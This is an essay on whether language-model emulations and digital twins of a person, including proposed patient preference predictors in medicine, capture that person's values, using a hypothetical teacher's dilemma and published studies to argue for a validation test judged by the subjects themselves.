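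Once Joan is dead, nobody can ask her to repeat a questionnaire or take part in a game alongside her emulation. Her daughter could still test the emulation before relying on it. She could keep back twenty of the letters, let the builder use the rest, and then ask the emulation about subjects on which Joan gives an opinion in those twenty. She would also need to ask the same questions of an ordinary chatbot that has been told only Joan's age, job and politics. If the chatbot did as well, the letters would have contributed very little to the emulation's opinions.

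## Whether an emulation carries over a person's values

If the emulation predicted the withheld letters better than an ordinary chatbot did, Joan Pritchard's daughter would know that it had picked up some of her mother's opinions, but not whether it could decide anything as Joan would. People who say that an emulation carries someone's values may mean that it predicts the opinions she would state, that it weighs reasons as she would in a new case, or that she would accept its judgments as speaking for her. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns predicting opinions.

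### A case missing from the record

Suppose Joan is alive and an examination board writes to her about coursework from 1994. Her closest friend at the school, Eileen, had raised several pupils' marks to get them over a grade boundary, and Joan knew. Neither the interview nor the letters mention this. In the interview Joan said she had never lied to a class, and in her letters she praised people who stand by their friends.

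An emulation could easily predict that Joan would tick "agree" for both honesty and loyalty on a questionnaire, but whether she tells the board depends on how much of one she would give up for the other. As a simplification, let h be the weight she gives honesty and l the weight she gives loyalty, and score the case 3 for what the truth would put right and 4 for the harm it would do Eileen. Joan tells the board if 3h is greater than 4l, or h is more than 1.33 times l. She stays silent if she gives the two equal weight and speaks up if she gives honesty one and a half times the weight of loyalty, though her questionnaire could look the same in both cases.

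Suppose the emulation correctly predicts that Joan would have told the board after giving Eileen a week to own up. Joan might still refuse to let it answer the letter, because she thinks anyone who informs on a friend ought to do it in person. She might also accept a judgment she wouldn't have reached, if she read the emulation's reply and thought it wiser than her own. So an accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for her acceptance.

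An emulation that is given a person's own reasons for a decision can still get the decision wrong. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* tested digital twins of 139 homeowners on advertising for windows and doors. One task was to rank three marketing claims, scored from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. When the twins also received the person's explanation of the ranking, but not the ranking itself, the average score rose from 0.370 to 0.611. The twins' comments on direct mail were also more analytical than the homeowners', averaging 2.18 against 1.31 on a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical), though a language model assigned those scores. Choosing windows is very different from betraying a friend, but if a twin can't reliably infer a ranking of marketing claims from the person's stated reasons, it is hard to be confident about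 Eileen.

### The same score from different answers

Psychologists have a standard test for whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups. Zhang and Ma (2026) applied it to people and their digital twins in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. A personality questionnaire has several items for each trait. People's answers to the items for one trait tend to rise and fall together, and each item has a loading, a number for how strongly it contributes to its trait. If the same items group together for people and twins, the questionnaire has the same broad structure in both groups. If the loadings also match, which psychologists call metric invariance, a given score means roughly the same thing in both.

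Zhang and Ma gave four language models varying amounts of information about each person, from demographics alone to a full record, and had the resulting digital twins answer two inventories of the "Big Five" personality traits. More information improved the predictions, and a selection of items related to the traits did nearly as well as the full record. On the first inventory, answers from twins run on Google's Gemma divided into the expected five traits under every condition, while answers from those run on Qwen did so under only one. None of the comparisons between people and twins achieved metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings (how strongly each item reflects its trait). On the second inventory, fewer than half of the items differed, but the human answers didn't divide neatly into five traits either.

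A twin can therefore match Joan's score for openness for different reasons. Joan might score highly because she loves an argument, even though paintings bore her, while her twin scores highly on everything that sounds cultured. The twin could then wrongly say that Joan would enjoy a trip to a gallery. But the test compares whole populations, so it can't show that any particular twin has the wrong structure. It also measures personality traits rather than values, so someone would need to run the same analysis on a values questionnaire to show that values are mismatched too.

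### Selective records and professed values

Joan's record is lopsided because she wrote to her sister when something had gone wrong and told the oral-history volunteer what she thought an archive would want. Adding more material of the same kind may not help. In the advertising study, people whose automated interviewer asked follow-up questions gave an average of 952 words each, while a second group who answered fixed questions gave 609. The twins built from the longer interviews predicted ratings and rankings no better than those built from the shorter answers.

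Material close to the question helps more. In the same study, showing a twin its subject's response to one commercial or mailing raised its accuracy on the other from 0.743 to 0.787. For Joan, one story about covering for a colleague would probably help more than fifty letters about the garden, but she may have had good reasons never to write that story down.

People also describe themselves as better, or at least more consistent, than they are. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) compared personas built from survey participants' stated beliefs about privacy with personas built from their reported behaviour. Reported behaviour was the better guide to an individual's decisions. Privacy is only one value, and participants supplied both kinds of answer themselves, so the study doesn't directly compare how people present themselves in public with how they are in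 private. Still, the result is a reason for caution about emulations built from speeches and published essays, which contain much of what the subject professed and little of what she did day to day.

### Values that change

The privacy study also tested how well personas last, using surveys nine years apart. Its measure compares the spread of predicted and actual answers across a group, and a score of 1 means that the two are identical. Personas built from attitudes in 2014 scored 0.808 on behaviour in the later survey, which means that about 19% of the predicted answers would have had to change for a perfect match. A baseline that used only the later survey scored 0.744. Personas built from behaviour in 2014 had gone out of date, so behavioural data, which best predicts an individual now, may be the first to expire. The paper suggests building personas on attitudes and periodically adding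 new behavioural data, but no new data can be collected from someone who has died.

Telling the model the date does little to help. Zhang and Ma had digital twins answer questions from the COVID-19 pandemic with and without dates and news of the time. The models usually identified the period, but the accuracy of the Gemma twins, for instance, stayed between 0.784 and 0.788. An emulation of Joan may correctly give the year as 2026 and still answer much as it would have for 2003.

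An emulation can also appear to change its mind when its subject wouldn't have. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) counted how often answers moved from one side of a scale's midpoint to the other. People surveyed ten days apart switched sides 8.1% of the time. Several standard kinds of simulated persona, run on a Qwen model, switched between 14.9% and 18.1% of the time, though nothing had happened to them in between. On a Gemma model, most kinds switched less often than people, and one switched only 0.4% of the time. Joan's daughter could keep asking the first model until she got the answer she wanted, or she might mistake the second model's rigidity for her mother's conviction.

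A better way to measure real drift would be to follow the same people over time. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this with a Dutch panel that repeatedly surveys the same households on subjects including religion, politics and social values. It builds a persona from each person's earlier answers and checks it against their later ones. Researchers could use the same panel to test whether the errors grow each year and whether they are largest for people whose values changed.

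### The model's own values

When the record doesn't cover something, the language model's training fills the gap, and developers train models to be decent. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests a case close to Joan's, in which someone witnesses a crime. It varies how serious the crime is and whether the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models each answered 1,296 prompts, which asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

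When asked what is right, the models nearly always favoured reporting the culprit, and every model's median rate was above 0.9. When asked what people do, they predicted much less reporting, and less still when the culprit was close to the witness. For a burglary by a best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right, but that people torn by loyalty often wouldn't do it. Although the models' predictions about people accounted for friendship, their answers about what they would do themselves mostly favoured reporting again.

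The study doesn't prove that an emulation of Joan would turn Eileen in, because none of the models was playing a particular person. But it suggests that the wording of the builder's instructions matters. "What would Joan do?" calls for a prediction, whereas "You are Joan. What do you do?" may bring out the model's own sense of duty. Most emulations use wording like the second.

Models also settle on a single answer more readily than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models chose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Across fourteen choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. Eight models answered each choice sixty times, and between 0.2% and 6.2% of their answers went against the majority. Sixty answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from sixty people, so this comparison alone can't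 show that a model is more decisive than any one person. But the models also rarely chose to flip a coin when offered the option. Training on a small set of human decisions made them more willing to express indecision, though still not in the way people did. An emulation that answers in four seconds misrepresents Joan if she would have agonised for a month, even if it reaches the same conclusion.

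Models also lack some common human intuitions. Many people think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing, and about 45% typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario that tests this. Among the twins that Zhang and Ma tested, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. Peng and colleagues also found twins too consistent. Being conservative was more strongly linked to opposing price regulation among the twins than among their human subjects. A model emulating a conservative who wants her bank fees capped would therefore tend to make her values more consistent than they are. Newer models may do this less, but that isn't a safe assumption, since developers want their models to be sensible and consistent.

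### The personalised patient preference predictor

The most developed proposal for letting an emulation's judgment count comes from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue feeding her artificially. Under the law in many places, the relative who decides, called a surrogate, should choose as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to follow that decision. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

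In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying the public to predict a patient's wishes from traits such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a category. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, health records, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or choices in a game designed to reveal trade-offs. They call the result a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. After the patient loses capacity, relatives could add what they know about her. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how certain she would be. Ideally, its use would be voluntary and require her advance consent. Surrogates with legal authority would decide how much to rely on it.

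One objection is that software can't appreciate a patient's reasons, and that respect for her autonomy requires someone who does. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife said she wanted, doctors follow it even if he never understood why. This reply works less well for cases she never discussed, where misunderstanding her reasons is the most likely way to get the answer wrong. Besides satisfying people's preferences, respect for autonomy may also require letting them work out which preferences they want to live by, and a prediction leaves that step out.

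Patients may also object to the method, for instance because they don't want doctors reading their social media. Defenders of the P4 reply that patients can exclude sources or refuse it altogether. Some critics add that people present a curated version of themselves online. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that people also do this when they plan their care with a doctor. This is fair, but it shows only that both kinds of record are flawed.

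Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised the concern that the underlying model may default to the views most common in its training data when a patient holds the opposite view. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical matter, since builders can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and quote another commentator's advice to build P4s "and find out". They are right that argument won't settle the question, but stronger fine-tuning can't add a patient's view on feeding tubes to a record that doesn't contain one.

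*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary if the patient's record shows what she wanted and unhelpful if it doesn't. In the first case, her family and doctors should read the record itself, with its date and context, because fine-tuning loses details such as whether she was joking or had just left a funeral. In the second, the P4 guesses from patterns in other people's writing and presents the guess in her voice. Critics disliked the older predictor because it also inferred a patient's wishes from other people. Marchegiani proposes software that searches the record and presents the patient's own words for and against a treatment, leaving the family to interpret them.

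The dilemma is strong but leaves out records that bear on a question without answering it. If Joan had nursed her father for two years and written about what she would and wouldn't have put him through, a friend could reasonably infer something about her own wishes, and so perhaps could a model. Marchegiani also argues that good results from interviews don't carry over to P4s, because years of someone's data wouldn't fit in a prompt. But Joan's entire record, dates included, would fit in a current model's prompt. The point about presentation still holds. The family should see the passages behind an inference, and Earp and colleagues themselves say that a P4 able to cite its reasons would be perhaps the most important advance.

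### How accurate relatives are

The case for a P4 rests heavily on how poorly surrogates predict patients' preferences. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found them wrong in roughly a third of cases. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Earlier conversations about the end of life don't seem to help much. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reports that they mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. Patients also change their minds, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% did so unpredictably.

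Nobody had published a formal test of a full P4 by April 2026, but there were two partial tests. Starke and Jox, despite their doubts, helped build the predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographics, one on data likely to be in health records and one on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. These were statistical models, not emulations, and they answered only one question. A program that gave everyone the most common answer might also score fairly well.

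In the other test, which Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between hypothetical treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five of a patient's earlier choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The earlier choices were of the same kind as the ones the model had to predict, so the task was much easier than predicting from old emails.

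Both results are about as good as typical estimates for surrogates, so a predictor could be useful to a patient with no family, or to a husband and parents who can't agree. Neither result shows that a predictor weighs reasons as the patient would, and similar accuracy doesn't settle who should decide. Many people want a relative to decide because of who the relative is, but that preference is weaker than it looks. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning how often surrogates don't know what patients want.

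### Better emulations take more from the person

A poor emulation attributes views to someone who doesn't hold them, which is Julia Angwin's complaint about advice that Grammarly presented under her name. An accurate emulation can also lack legitimacy. If the advice had been exactly what Angwin would have given, the company would have been selling her professional judgment without asking her.

The same is true in private life. An accurate emulation of Joan would reveal whether she would have protected Eileen, even though she had chosen to tell nobody. Unlike a bad emulation, it would also let other people use her judgment as often as they liked. A relative who wanted the house sold could try two hundred arguments on it overnight and bring the living Joan the one that worked.

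Misattribution does not fall in proportion to the error rate. Suppose an emulation of a woman named Joan gives a thousand answers. If 30% are wrong, its users soon learn to check, but if 3% are wrong, they stop checking and accept thirty false statements as Joan's. Some of those will concern the unusual cases in which her family most wanted her advice.

Permission can reduce the problem if it depends on how accurate the emulation is. Joan can't sensibly agree to an emulation's use before anyone knows this, because an inaccurate one threatens her reputation and an accurate one threatens her privacy and independence. A builder should test the emulation, show her the results and then ask her permission again for each use. She might let an accurate emulation explain her views on the mills but forbid anyone to ask it what would change her mind.

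### A test with the subject as judge

A study that could settle whether emulations carry over a person's values would need living subjects, new cases and comparisons that most experiments have left out. Researchers might recruit 300 adults, interview each for two hours, and collect their private messages and anything they had published. For each person, they would build three emulations, using the private material, the public material and both, then leave them unchanged.

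A month later, each subject would decide forty moral dilemmas that appear nowhere in the record. The dilemmas would be grouped into families, with one fact changed at a time. In Joan's family of dilemmas, Eileen is either a close friend or just a colleague, and the altered marks either deprived another pupil of a university place or harmed nobody. Which facts make Joan switch from staying silent to telling the board would show how she weighs honesty against loyalty. An emulation that weighs them as she does should switch in the same places. Subjects would repeat some dilemmas after two weeks, so that their own inconsistency is not mistaken for an error in the emulation.

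The researchers would put the same dilemmas to a close relative, to the same model given only demographic facts, and to the same model given the record of someone of similar age, job and politics. They would also calculate the most common answer among the other subjects. If the emulation matched Joan's switches no better than the model given a stranger's record did, her own record would have added nothing about how she weighs reasons, even if it predicted her opinions well.

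The subjects would then review judgments without knowing where they came from. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), the 88 crowd workers answered each question themselves before seeing their digital twin's prediction, so the prediction couldn't sway them. Subjects in the new study would do the same for half of the review cases. For the other half they would read the judgments first, because an emulation in use will often speak on matters its subject hasn't considered. Each subject would see judgments from the emulation, the relative and the comparison models, mixed with some of their own from a month earlier. An editor would rewrite them all in the same plain prose, because Joan might otherwise approve a reply for its joke about the boiler rather than for its judgment.

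Subjects would say whether they would have reached each judgment, whether the reasons were theirs, and whether they would let someone give it to their family, or to the public, in their name. Some subjects would receive an equally well-written case for the opposite conclusion. If people accepted both versions about as often, the review would be measuring persuasion rather than values.

An emulation would pass if it matched its subject's switches better than the relative and every comparison did, and if subjects accepted its judgments nearly as often as their own. If it matched the switches but subjects refused to let it speak for them, it would be a good predictor but would have no authority. The researchers should publish separate results for people with unusual views, because an average can hide how well the emulations match them. They should also repeat the study with the same emulations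 one and five years later.

Joan's daughter would still learn from such a study only how well a method works for other people. Joan could do better by reviewing her own emulation while she is alive. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for its subject to correct and approve. Joan could go through a hundred of her emulation's judgments in the same way, strike out the ones she rejects and write down why. Her approval would cover only those hundred cases, but for those her daughter would have Joan's own decision.
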